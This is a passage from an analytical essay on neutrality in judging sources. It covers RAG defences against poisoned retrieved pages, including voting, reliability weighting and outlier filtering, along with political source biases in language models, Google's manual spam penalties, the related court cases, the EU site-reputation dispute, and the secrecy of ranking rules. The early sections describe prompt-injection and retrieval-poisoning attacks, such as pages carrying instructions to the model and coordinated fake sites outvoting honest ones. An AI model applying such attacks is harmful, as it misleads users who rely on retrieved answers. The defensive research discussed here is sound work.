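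RobustRAG names no trusted source and gives every retrieved page equal weight. But Xiang and colleagues assume that few of those pages are bad, because they say the search engine is trusted and an attacker is unlikely to control all its top results. RobustRAG therefore treats pages equally only after the search engine has chosen ten of them. That choice may reflect penalties that staff imposed by hand, and Google has extended its spam policy to its AI answers. If the search engine did nothing about spam, someone with six cheap websites could win the vote.

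Voting also penalises honest sources that are more up to date than the rest. Suppose a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug, and one page in ten gives the new figure. A system that only counts answers can't tell this page from one that an attacker planted.

Later systems make similar assumptions about how many pages are honest. Tan and colleagues compare groups of pages. Their system represents each possible group of n pages as a point, so that groups with similar meanings lie close together, and finds the smallest ball containing more than half the points. It then uses the group at the centre. With K pages, of which ε are bad, this requires that

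C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n pages from K. In words, more than half of the groups must contain no bad page at all, which is a stricter requirement than an honest majority of pages. Ten pages form 120 groups of three. Two bad pages leave only 56 clean groups, so the condition already fails. In groups of two it would hold, with 28 clean pairs out of 45, but would fail with a third bad page.

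On one dataset where 20% of the retrieved texts were bad, this system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. The theorem limits how far bad pages can shift the system's summary of the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary would be right without them.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) removes pages that look like outliers, but this filtering is guaranteed to work only if most pages are honest. It also assumes that the attacker has no access to the model that measures how unusual a page is, so it depends partly on secrecy. *GuardRAG* (2026) does almost the opposite, removing clusters of pages that look suspiciously coordinated. Its main risk is that honest pages which closely agree can look coordinated too. If ten diabetes charities repeat the same standard advice, GuardRAG might remove advice that a voting system will adopt. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina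 had the same trouble telling spam rings from hobbyists' web rings.

### Weighting pages by a reliability score

Shen and colleagues add the search engine's ranking to the vote. Their system has the model answer from each page separately, uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of pages without a contradiction. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. Suppose pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5, but 3 and 5 contradict each other. The system keeps page 3, which ranks higher, and drops page 5.

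If at most a fifth of the pages are bad and the second model rarely makes mistakes, the chance that a bad page survives shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The comparison with RobustRAG uses GPT-4o-mini on short questions with ten retrieved pages. The attacker controls one page, which contains instructions to the model.

| Correct answers | No attack | Attack on the top page | Attack on the tenth page |
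|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Using the ranking barely reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking, and it protects well against a bad page low in the results but less well against one at the top. A second version, for longer lists of results, makes this trade-off explicit by giving each page 0.9 times the weight of the page above it. With 50 pages, the top ten hold about 65% of the total weight, and the first page has about 175 times the weight of the last. With one of the smaller models, accuracy on recent-news questions stayed at 72% when the bad page came last, but fell to 54% when it came first.

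Even people who worked on both systems disagree about whether the ranking deserves this role. Xiang and colleagues declined to use it because attackers can manipulate rankings. Shen and colleagues use it because search engines have spent over two decades making manipulation difficult. Both positions are reasonable, but under the second, a developer who judges no sites still applies the search engine's judgement of each one. Shen and colleagues also allow other weights, including PageRank or a learned reliability score. With weights like those from CrediBench, the system would apply the opinions of professional raters instead.

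The method also suits questions with one correct answer better than requests for recommendations. If nine pages name Everest and one names Fuji, the second model can spot the contradiction. If the question is about the best Mexican restaurant in Austin, honest pages will recommend different places. Either the second model treats these differences as contradictions and drops honest pages, or it accepts them and the invented restaurant stays in. Zhang and colleagues didn't test defences of this kind, and many of their questions were requests for recommendations.

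In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) calculate reliability scores without asking anyone to rate the sources. They query each source separately with a set of factual questions.

1. Start by giving all N sources the same weight.
2. For each question, take the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Let w be the share of a source's answers that match these winning answers, leaving out questions it doesn't answer.
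4. Set the source's new weight to v = N·w − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

In one of their examples, two of six sources give November 2018 as the date a television series returned, one gives November 2017, and the other three give no answer. A plain vote picks 2018, but the system weights sources by how often they have matched the winning answers, and it correctly picks 2017. The two sources for 2018 had matched 26% and 32% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, while the source for 2017 had matched 89% of the time and has a weight of 4.34.

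Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, each of which was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Plain voting got much worse once more than four were unreliable, while the weighted method held up better. This is consistent with the one-half limit, because if five sources coordinated on the same false answers to every question, they would win every vote in the first round, and the method would then score them as perfectly reliable and the honest sources as worthless. The method's success with a majority of unreliable sources probably depends on those sources contradicting one another.

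Hwang and colleagues tried the method on real claims by two politicians and one account on X, checking the claims against Google News. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with fact-checkers' figures of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. This is encouraging, but Google News may well have returned the fact-checkers' own articles about the politicians, in which case the method was partly copying their verdicts. They admit that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

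A neutral designer can use this procedure to get a reliability score for each named source without judging the sources herself. She chooses only the questions and a symmetric rule that rewards agreement. This rule disadvantages sources that are right when most others are wrong.

### Preferences that models already have

Experiments suggest that language models aren't neutral between sources even without these defences, in which case adding them would not be a loss of neutrality. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting facts attributed to different sources. The models preferred government sources to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. They also preferred more popular sources, and most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people.

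*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models select news stories and then swapped the names of the outlets. This is almost a direct test of symmetry, and the models failed it. They favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still selected right-leaning stories when such an outlet appeared to have published them. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

The swaps show that the name matters independently of the text, but they don't show whether the favoured outlets are more accurate. An older study, *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), asked models to cite from a list of ten outlets. ChatGPT and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN far more than Fox News or the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear in Gemini, but 99% of Gemini's citations were to sources outside the list, so this is little evidence of its politics.

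A model's preference for governments over individuals as sources may not protect it against planted comments. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often repeated a single sentence from a Reddit page. This is probably because models use such preferences mainly to settle conflicts, and nothing else the agents had read contradicted the claim that an invented restaurant was good. The same explanation would apply to Germain's hot dog example.

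Separating the pages, as RobustRAG does, should weaken such preferences, since the model never processes two named sources side by side. If so, the defended system would be more symmetric than the undefended one. I don't know of a test of this, but one would be easy to run by swapping the outlets' names with and without RobustRAG.

Preferences acquired in training are hard to attribute to anyone. The developer chose the training data and methods, but may have had no opinion about any particular newspaper. By contrast, a developer who instructs the model in writing to trust health ministries over forums is judging the reliability of a class of source. An instruction that names particular sites works like a seed set or a blacklist. Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier method that labels each retrieved document as having high or low credibility, according to its source's reputation, and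 includes the label in the prompt. They object that many sources have no established reputation, and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. One advantage of written instructions is that a developer can publish them, whereas people outside the company can discover a preference from training only by running experiments like these.

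## Manual penalties in web search

Search engines wrote rules about sources long before AI developers began giving models instructions. Google enforces its spam policies partly through manual actions, in which a person judges a specific site, so one might expect this defence to involve judgements of reliability.

### How a manual action works

A manual action goes roughly as follows.

1. Google detects a possible violation through its automated systems. Anyone can also report a site, although Google says that it uses these reports to improve the systems.
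2. A reviewer looks at the site.
3. If the reviewer finds a violation, Google lowers the pages in its results or removes them. It can do this to a whole site or to one section.
4. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its dashboard for people who run websites.
5. The owner fixes the problem, or disputes that there was one, and sends Google a reconsideration request.

Google defines spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". The definition now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search, reportedly since 15 May 2026. Germain's article about his hot-dog championship would probably count as spam under this definition. Google may also act against practices it hasn't listed, so a site owner who has read the whole list still can't be sure of not being penalised.

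The listed practices call for quite different judgements:

| Practice | What Google has to establish | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaking | The site shows search engines one page and visitors another, in order to deceive | Conduct |
| Link spam | Someone paid for or swapped links in order to raise a ranking | Conduct |
| Scaled content abuse | Someone produced many pages mainly for ranking, with little value to readers | Conduct and value |
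| Thin affiliation | A shop's partner copied the shop's product descriptions and added nothing | Value |
| Scam and fraud | The site impersonates a business or intentionally gives false information about one | Truth |

A reviewer can check for cloaking by fetching the page twice, once as a search engine and once as a visitor. Link spam takes more investigation. Google lets advertisers pay for links if the page's code marks them as sponsored, so that they pass no ranking credit. The charity that paid a hundred bloggers could therefore have kept its links and avoided a penalty by having the bloggers mark them.

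Google judges a page's value separately from its accuracy. A copied description of a vacuum cleaner may be true, but Google would still count the page as thin because readers can get the same text from the manufacturer. The rule on scams does depend on truth, since a site that offers customer support for a bank is fraudulent if a stranger runs it instead of the bank. By the test proposed earlier, this is a reliability judgement, but a narrow one about who is behind a site and what they sell. It wouldn't cover someone who sincerely believed that raw food cures diabetes.

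Google also relies on some judgements made by outsiders. If it receives many valid copyright complaints about a site, it can also rank the rest of the site lower, and it does something similar with defamation complaints and court-ordered removals. Defamation usually depends on whether a damaging statement is false, so other people's findings about truth can affect a site's rank even when nobody at Google has formed a view.

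### Search King and the ranking as an opinion

Owners who couldn't get a penalty lifted have occasionally sued. Search King, the Oklahoma company whose PageRank score halved in 2002, had recently started an advertising network. According to InternetNews' *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*, the network sold text ads on sites with high PageRank scores, and its chief executive said that Google downgraded those sites after learning of this. The network set its prices partly by the scores and competed with Google's own advertising business. Search King got its score back in November 2002 but continued the suit "as a matter of principle", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

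Contrary to Grimmelmann's account, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Google admitted in the litigation that it had lowered the scores of Search King's sites. Google's main defence was that a PageRank score is "simply Google's view or opinion" of how important a site is, and that the First Amendment protects opinions.

The court agreed. It refused Search King a preliminary injunction in January 2003 (Samson, *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*) and dismissed the case that May. The court called the rankings "constitutionally protected opinions" (quoted in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*). The judge reasoned that there is "no conceivable way to prove" that the relative significance Google assigns to a site is false (quoted in Reason's *Google News*, 2003).

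Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) reproduces a comment from someone identifying himself as Search King's lawyer, who objected that Google had patented PageRank, that its inventors had presented it as truly objective, and that nobody can "invent" an opinion. A contributor to the piece thought that rankings need not reflect any particular person's judgement, although Google's formula does extract the collective judgement of everyone who writes web pages.

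That description fits the scores that the formula produces, but not a score that an employee has lowered. If the formula gave Search King an 8 and someone at Google changed it to a 4, the 4 reflects that person's judgement, not the judgement of the people who write web pages. The employee's judgement may well have been correct, and it may have concerned only how Search King sold ads. But the court's reasoning applies equally to both numbers, because nobody can prove either false.

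Some of the facts behind the score of 4 could be proved, however. Invoices, for example, would show whether Search King priced ads by PageRank. A judgement about conduct can therefore be wrong in a way that, in the court's view, a ranking can't.

### e-ventures and the irrelevance of motive

In 2014 Google told e-ventures Worldwide, an online publisher, that it was manually removing 231 of the company's websites from its search results because it had identified them as "pure spam". Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that all or most of the company's web addresses eventually disappeared from the results, and that e-ventures alleged Google was using the removals to force it to buy advertising.

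The federal court in Florida at first let the case go ahead. It accepted that publishers have discretion over editorial judgements, but e-ventures had alleged that Google acted from anti-competitive motives rather than editorial judgement. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right To Drop* (2016) criticised the ruling on the ground that it would be dangerous for courts to tell a website what its search results must include.

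In February 2017 the court ruled for Google without a trial. Goldman's *First Amendment Protects Google’s De-Indexing of “Pure Spam” Websites* distinguishes Google's two defences. The first was Section 230(c)(2), a federal law that shields online services when they remove material they consider objectionable. The court agreed that spam could qualify, but found enough circumstantial evidence about Google's motives to require a trial on that defence. Google won on the second defence, the First Amendment, because the court held that it protects editorial judgements "no matter the motive".

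Judge Paul Magnuson compared Google's decisions to a newspaper editor's choice of front-page stories, according to *District Court Holds Google Search Results Protected by First Amendment* by Wilson Sonsini, Google's law firm in the case. In the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Court Says Google Has A First Amendment Right To Delist* (2017), the comparison covers both rankings and decisions about whether a site breaks Google's guidelines. He also held that removing a site isn't a false statement about it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017), which also reports that Google had made no public announcement about e-ventures.

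The opinion defence doesn't show that Google ranks sites by what it thinks of them. "Opinion" in this legal sense only means something that nobody can prove false, so a designer who counted links by a fixed formula and had no view about any site could use the same defence.

According to *Does the First Amendment Immunize Google's Search Engine Search Results*, Google commissioned a 2012 paper in which Eugene Volokh, a law professor, compared search results to a newspaper's op-ed page. An op-ed editor reads the columns and chooses writers partly by whether she thinks they know what they're talking about. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the notice about Jew Watch in which Google said that its employees' beliefs did not affect the results. Google can consistently hold that it is entitled to act like an editor but chooses not to, though it then needs some evidence that it doesn't act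 like one. Its court victories don't provide any, because a court doesn't need to determine Google's motive if that motive can't make Google lose the case. Nobody established at a trial why Google had removed e-ventures' sites.

### Pages that borrow a site's reputation

Google's most disputed manual actions concern what it calls site reputation abuse, known in the search trade as parasite SEO. For example, a lender that charges very high interest might write a page of payday-loan reviews and pay a university to host it. The page would rank well because Google's systems give weight to the usual quality of the university's pages. The practice involves no false identities and often no bought links.

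Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. This is useful because a newspaper's latest article can rank well before anyone has linked to it. It also means that any established site can charge third parties to publish pages on its domain, where they benefit from the site's reputation.

Google announced a rule against the practice on 5 March 2024 and began enforcing it on 6 May through manual reviews instead of an algorithm. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that early penalties fell mainly on coupon partnerships and sponsored sections. Forbes removed its coupon directory that May.

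At first the rule had an exception for publishers who kept editorial oversight of sponsored sections. Google removed it on 19 November 2024. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google explained that it had reviewed licensing agreements, partial ownership and other arrangements, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the third-party nature of the content. Third-party content meant anything by a separate entity, including freelancers and others whom the host doesn't directly employ. Hosting such content was a violation only if it was done to exploit the host's ranking.

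The remedies suggest that Google was mostly judging conduct. A publisher could usually resolve the penalty by moving the offending pages, unchanged, to a new domain with no reputation of its own, which shouldn't have worked if Google had objected to what the pages said. Moving them to another folder on the same site would not resolve it and might count as evasion. Google also asked publishers not to redirect visitors from the old address and to mark any links from the old site so that they passed no credit.

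### The dispute in Europe

In January 2025 Google extended enforcement to parts of Europe, apparently including Germany by the 29th. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) quotes Christian Kunz, a German search specialist, who checked the results for Zalando discount codes. Many news sites had previously ranked for that search, but the top results no longer contained third-party content. Kunz inferred that Google had "probably" taken its first manual actions in the country.

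That April, the Hamburg media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission that the policy penalised websites, according to The Star's *Google's spam policy hit by EU antitrust complaint from German media company* (2025). Associations of European newspaper and magazine publishers had made a similar complaint. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) collects their objections, many of them from Richard Reeves, who runs a trade association for online publishers. Reeves said publishers did not know how many freelancers they could use before Google became suspicious. He also described a publisher that dropped its outside coupon providers as soon as Google announced the policy and took all the work in-house. Google penalised it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered.

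Reeves represents the penalised side, and the reviewer may have had evidence he left out. But if his account is right, Google treated a section as third-party when the publisher's own staff were producing it.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest platforms. Articles 6(5) and 6(12) require Google to rank sites and give businesses access to its search engine on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The Commission aims to finish within 12 months and can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a first infringement, according to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, which closely follows the Commission's announcement. The Commission found indications that Google was demoting publishers for using "a common and legitimate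 way" to earn money from their sites. SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected ‘demoting’ of news sites* (2025) reports that in some cases users would no longer find the demoted pages. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* quotes Teresa Ribera, the responsible commissioner, as worried about publishers losing revenue "at a difficult time for the industry".

The Commission is concerned that Google has drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in the wrong place, not that it has misjudged whether publishers tell the truth. Somebody has to choose where that line goes, as with Gillespie's continuum of links.

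Google answered the same day with *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, which called the investigation misguided and appealed to the principle that a site may not pay or deceive its way to a better ranking. The post added that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. It doesn't name the court or the case, so readers can't easily check how similar the claim was. Consistent application would show only that Google treated publishers alike under its rule, which is neutrality in the sense of generality.

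Google's principle is about conduct, but its examples are payday loans, weight-loss pills and scammers, which make the rule sound like protection against bad information. The rule also applies to a newspaper's coupon page with codes that work, the sort of page publishers were trying to defend.

Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, suspected a commercial motive. Kirkwood quotes his claim that Google launched its own coupon services in the affected markets directly after penalising all its rivals. If he is right, Google acted out of self-interest rather than concern about the sites' reliability or conduct. A similar allegation did not change the outcome in e-ventures, but it could matter a great deal under a European law that requires non-discriminatory ranking.

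Critics of the Commission also complained of uneven burdens. According to PPC Land, the content strategist Lars Lofgren argued that the Commission was defending large publishers' spam revenue while ignoring algorithm changes that had wiped out thousands of independent sites. When Google enforces the rule, small coupon sites with no newspaper behind them do better and newspapers do worse, so no version of the rule, including having none, is likely to suit both.

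### The change of August 2026

On 28 August 2026 Google announced a partial concession. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), from 30 August manual actions for site reputation no longer affect the results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own. Users elsewhere still see the demotion. Google said it remained concerned that an overbroad reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. A Reuters story, carried by The Express Tribune as *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), described the change as an attempt to avoid a fine. PPC Land pointed out that Google's post didn't say the investigation was over.

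Demotion depends on where the person searching is, not where the site is based. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the same page can now rank differently for people in different places. A German newspaper's coupon section can still disappear for readers in New York, while an American newspaper's section escapes demotion for readers in Berlin.

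Separation wasn't new. Google had said in November 2024 that it already had systems for treating distinctive sections of a site as standalone sites, and that a section which lost traffic this way hadn't been demoted. A simple model shows when separation differs from demotion, though the two may look the same to a publisher losing traffic.

Google doesn't publish its formula, but suppose a page's score is an average of its host's quality D and its own quality Q:

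score = w·D + (1 − w)·Q

Let w be 0.5 and the average quality of a newspaper's pages be 90. The newspaper hosts a coupon section that competes with an independent coupon site of quality 60. Separation replaces D with the section's own quality, and demotion sets the section's score to zero.

| | Weak section | Strong section | Independent site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own quality | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Score with the host's credit | 65 | 82.5 | 60 |
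| Score after separation | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| Score after demotion | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With the newspaper's credit, the weak section ranks above a better independent site, which is the problem Google says it wants to solve. Separation and demotion both solve it, but demotion also pushes the strong section below a worse site. Demotion takes a further 40 points from the weak section and a further 75 from the strong one, so it most heavily punishes the section that readers would have found most useful.

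PPC Land worries that, in Europe, the change removes the deterrent to renting out sections of a site. In this model, a tenant with a weak section has little reason to stay once separation has taken full effect, because the section then ranks as it would on a new domain. The worry is more serious before then, because Google says that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the host's ranking signals. Someone with a casino page may therefore earn good money for weeks or months and then move to another newspaper.

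### Who decides what is third-party

To lower a section below its own merits, someone must decide that it deserves to be punished, and by how much. Separating the section requires no such decision, so it is closer to discarding the charity's bought links than to fining the charity for buying them. The ranking formula still has to assess the separated section's quality, but it does this for every site.

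Both remedies nevertheless depend on a reviewer deciding whether a section really belongs to its host, using the same criteria that Google applies worldwide. The European change altered the consequences of that decision, but Google still makes it.

Google has also changed its criteria again. In November 2024 it said that no amount of involvement by the host made a difference. In its current policy, Google tells owners that reviewers look for "sufficient input, editorial oversight, or contribution from the host site". Reviewers consider several factors, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself: whether the section's design matches the host's, whether it names a responsible author, whether its quality is lower than the rest of the site's, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

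In its worked examples, Google says it is unlikely to act against a publisher's coupon section that an outside company helps to run, if readers can reach the section from the main page and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Outside the EEA, it is likely to act against an unsigned article on a business publication's site that links to a marketplace for CBD oils (a cannabis product) and duplicates text from the marketplace. Google's reasons are that the article has no clear author, doesn't fit the publication and came from somewhere else, and they don't include whether CBD oil is beneficial.

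A reviewer's opinion about accuracy could still affect the quality factor. If the CBD article made false medical claims, a reviewer might count these as a fall in quality and penalise it, while sparing an accurate article with the same layout and commercial arrangement. By the earlier test, that would be partly a reliability judgement. It would be an odd one, because the reviewer compares the page with its host, so the same false article on a careless tabloid's site would show no fall in quality.

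Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this happens, because reviewers weigh several factors together. Google now promises sites in the EEA quick answers to reconsideration requests, with more detail about its reasons, and eligible sites can then take a dispute to mediation. A mediator who regularly saw those reasons might notice if accuracy kept influencing decisions. PPC Land noted that Google didn't say in its announcement who the mediators would be or whether their conclusions would be binding on the company.

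### What the two sets of results could show

A page with a site reputation penalty can now have two ranks for the same search, which gives researchers an unusual opportunity. They could run English-language searches from Ireland, which is in the EEA, and from Britain, which isn't, before and after 30 August. The effect of the change on a page's position is then

(Ireland after − Ireland before) − (Britain after − Britain before)

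Suppose a penalised coupon page was 40th in both countries. If it rises to 12th in Ireland and 38th in Britain, the calculation gives −28 − (−2) = −26, so the change moved it up 26 places. Subtracting the British figure removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as the spam update Google rolled out worldwide on 18 August.

It doesn't remove changes confined to Europe, and a large one came almost at once. The Straits Times' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* describes how Google rearranged its European results on 8 September to give more prominence to comparison services for hotels, airlines and restaurants. A researcher could choose searches that this change barely affected, perhaps for diet pills or payday loans. That would be better than stopping measurement before 8 September, which would leave nine days, probably too few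 to see the effects of separation.

The timing of the changes could be informative, because Google has promised to lift existing penalties in the EEA, whereas separation is gradual and not automatic. A strong section might therefore rise in Ireland when its penalty ends, then fall as it loses its host's credit. In the model above, its score would go from 0 to 82.5 and then to 75. The fall would indicate how much of its score had come from the host, and the remaining gap between Ireland and Britain would indicate how much of the old penalty was punishment. Real ranks would be harder to interpret, because Google is lifting the penalties on competing newspapers' coupon sections at the same time. Researchers would also need publishers to share their Search Console notices, since outsiders can't otherwise tell which sections Google has separated.

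The comparison can't show whether the reviewers were right, because both sets of results rest on the same reviews. It also can't show whether the reviewers' opinions about accuracy influenced their decisions. To test that, a researcher would need sections that had the same hosting arrangements but differed in accuracy, and would need to know which ones Google had penalised and which it had reviewed and cleared. Publishers could report the penalties, but only Google could supply the list of cleared sections.

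## Hidden ranking rules and the case for secrecy

Google tells site owners about manual penalties, but it does most of its work against manipulation through a ranking formula that it keeps secret. The argument for secrecy is that spammers can learn what to fake from a published rule. If a search engine discounts links between sites that share an internet address, for example, a spammer who knows this will pay for separate addresses.

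Now suppose the same engine also takes 20 points off forty sites that recommend raw-food diets, because an engineer thinks the diets are quackery. Like the spammer, the owners of those sites see that their pages have dropped, and nobody will tell them why. Because both rules are secret, outsiders can't check whether the formula includes the engineer's opinions.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for the discount than for the list of forty names, though. Publishing the discount would show spammers how to avoid it. The list wouldn't teach anyone how to forge a signal. At worst, the owners would move to new domains, which they could do anyway once they noticed their rankings drop. A designer who refuses to discuss ranking at all is using a good reason for hiding the discount to hide the list as well.

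### Publishing a rule and expecting people to game it

It isn't obvious that secrecy produces better decisions, even for rules about signals. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) proposed a model in which the designer anticipates gaming when choosing a rule, then publishes it. In their opening example, a school learns that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school admits pupils on this basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

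The model is a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, and each person then decides whether to change those features. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will change their features if doing so costs less than 2 and gets them accepted. The designer wants the rule to be right about what people were like before they changed anything.

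Suppose a search engine wants to list good health sites, and that good sites have at least 61 honest links while bad ones have at most 60. A fake link costs $10 and a listing is worth $200, so an owner will buy up to 19 links but not 20. The results depend on where the engine sets the bar and on what owners believe about it:

| Links required | What owners believe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | Nothing, so nobody buys links | The engine lists exactly the good sites |
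| 61 | 61 | Bad sites with 42 to 60 links also get in |
| 80 | 80 | The engine lists exactly the good sites, but those with 61 to 79 links have to buy more |
| 80 | 75 | Good sites with 61 to 79 links miss out |
| 80 | 90 | Good sites with 61 to 70 links miss out |

Defenders of secrecy have the first row in mind, and no other row does better. But that result lasts only while site owners don't know the rule. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. The published bar of 80 is just as accurate and doesn't depend on secrecy. It does cost honest sites money, though, since a good clinic with 61 links must spend $190 on fake links to get the listing it deserves.

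A designer who uses this method doesn't need to punish anyone for buying links, or even find out who did. But she does need to know that good sites have more than 60 links, which she learns from examples that somebody has already labelled good or bad. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where the labels separated spam from ordinary reviews. If doctors had instead labelled health sites by accuracy, the threshold would reflect their judgements of reliability, even though everyone could read it. So publishing a rule doesn't ensure that its designer has avoided judging sources.

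The method also has computational limits. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of faking takes certain forms, but showed that the problem is intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be intractable to find even a rule that no small change would improve, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

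### When hiding the rule makes it less accurate

The last two rows of the table illustrate a result from *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a firm that raises its bar to allow for gaming and then keeps the bar secret. People guess the rule from decisions they have seen, and their wrong guesses lead the firm to misjudge them. An owner who thinks the bar is 75 buys links up to 75 and fails, while one who thinks it is 90 may decide it is out of reach.

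Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. They prove that secrecy raises the error rate if it changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 3% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. Those changes can correct mistakes for at most 3% of people, so they create new mistakes for at least 7%, and the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

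They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending site. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions. The reduction was still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. People with few connections on the site suffered most because they had little to learn from. Websites probably differ in the same way, since a large publisher, unlike a hobbyist, can hire consultants to work out what Google rewards. A secret rule can therefore put some sources at a disadvantage even if it treats their signals alike.

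The theorem doesn't imply that secrecy always hurts the firm, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it helped. The firm in their model also mistakenly expects people to respond to the real rule, even though it hides that rule from them. A firm that could predict people's guesses about the rule would do better.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who keeps changing the rule. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can multiply the designer's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. It can also multiply them by the number of starting positions from which people can fake the same profile. Both results are worst cases for designers who don't randomise,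 so secrecy might cause far fewer extra mistakes for a real search engine.

Other work suggests that publishing part of the rule can be best. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the designer can announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. In a small example based on one in the paper, two thirds of sites are good, acceptance is worth 1, and a bad site can imitate a good one at a cost of 0.75. If the designer publishes the rule, every bad site imitates and is accepted, so only two thirds of the decisions are right. If she instead says only that she is using one of two rules, which site owners think equally likely, and imitation would satisfy just one of them, then imitating has an expected benefit of 0.5. That is less than its cost, so bad sites don't imitate and every decision is right.

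In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) have the designer choose the real rule and the decoys together. On artificial data built to show the effect, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% when people knew that the rule was one of two, and 99.2% when they knew it was one of three. They conclude that neither full disclosure nor complete secrecy is best.

I doubt this would carry over well to web spam. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are cautious and go to the trouble of changing only if they would then pass under every possible rule. A spammer with a thousand domains can take more risks, tailoring a few of them to each possible rule and copying whatever works.

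### Whether disclosure really helps people game the system

Legal scholars have debated a similar question in less mathematical terms. In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe a series of moves and countermoves in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and designers correct for it. They call a change gaming only if it doesn't alter the quality the algorithm is meant to measure. In their view, the law already encourages some kinds of gaming and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

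Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the algorithm relies on an input that is loosely connected to what it is meant to measure, and people can easily change that input and understand how the algorithm combines it with the others. An algorithm with hundreds of inputs may have many that are easy to change, but someone trying to game it might have to change dozens of them together.

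A designer can safely disclose that a ranking uses a particular signal if that signal is hard to fake. The most useful signals are easy to produce for people who have the quality in question and hard for everyone else. A clinic with a medical licence can easily display its number, while a quack would have to qualify as a doctor or forge a licence. A search engine could announce that it favours clinics whose licence it has checked, and this would help the quack very little. But such signals tend to favour institutions, as TrustRank's seeds did.

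It is also easy to misjudge what is hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of lie detectors, which measure bodily reactions that people supposedly can't control. People can learn to control them, reportedly without much effort.

Cofone and Strandburg's case seems weakest for search engines. They point out that people can rarely falsify the data an algorithm uses. A borrower, for example, can't edit a credit bureau's records. But a website's owner writes the pages that the search engine reads and can create many of the links. The owner can change one page, watch its rank and try again the next day, which makes a complicated formula much easier to explore. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, support openness about credit scores but accept that gaming, such as through link farms, is a real concern for search engines. Reddit published most of its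 code but kept its "vote fuzzing" secret to hinder spambots. X, however, publishes the code that scores its crowd-written fact-checks.

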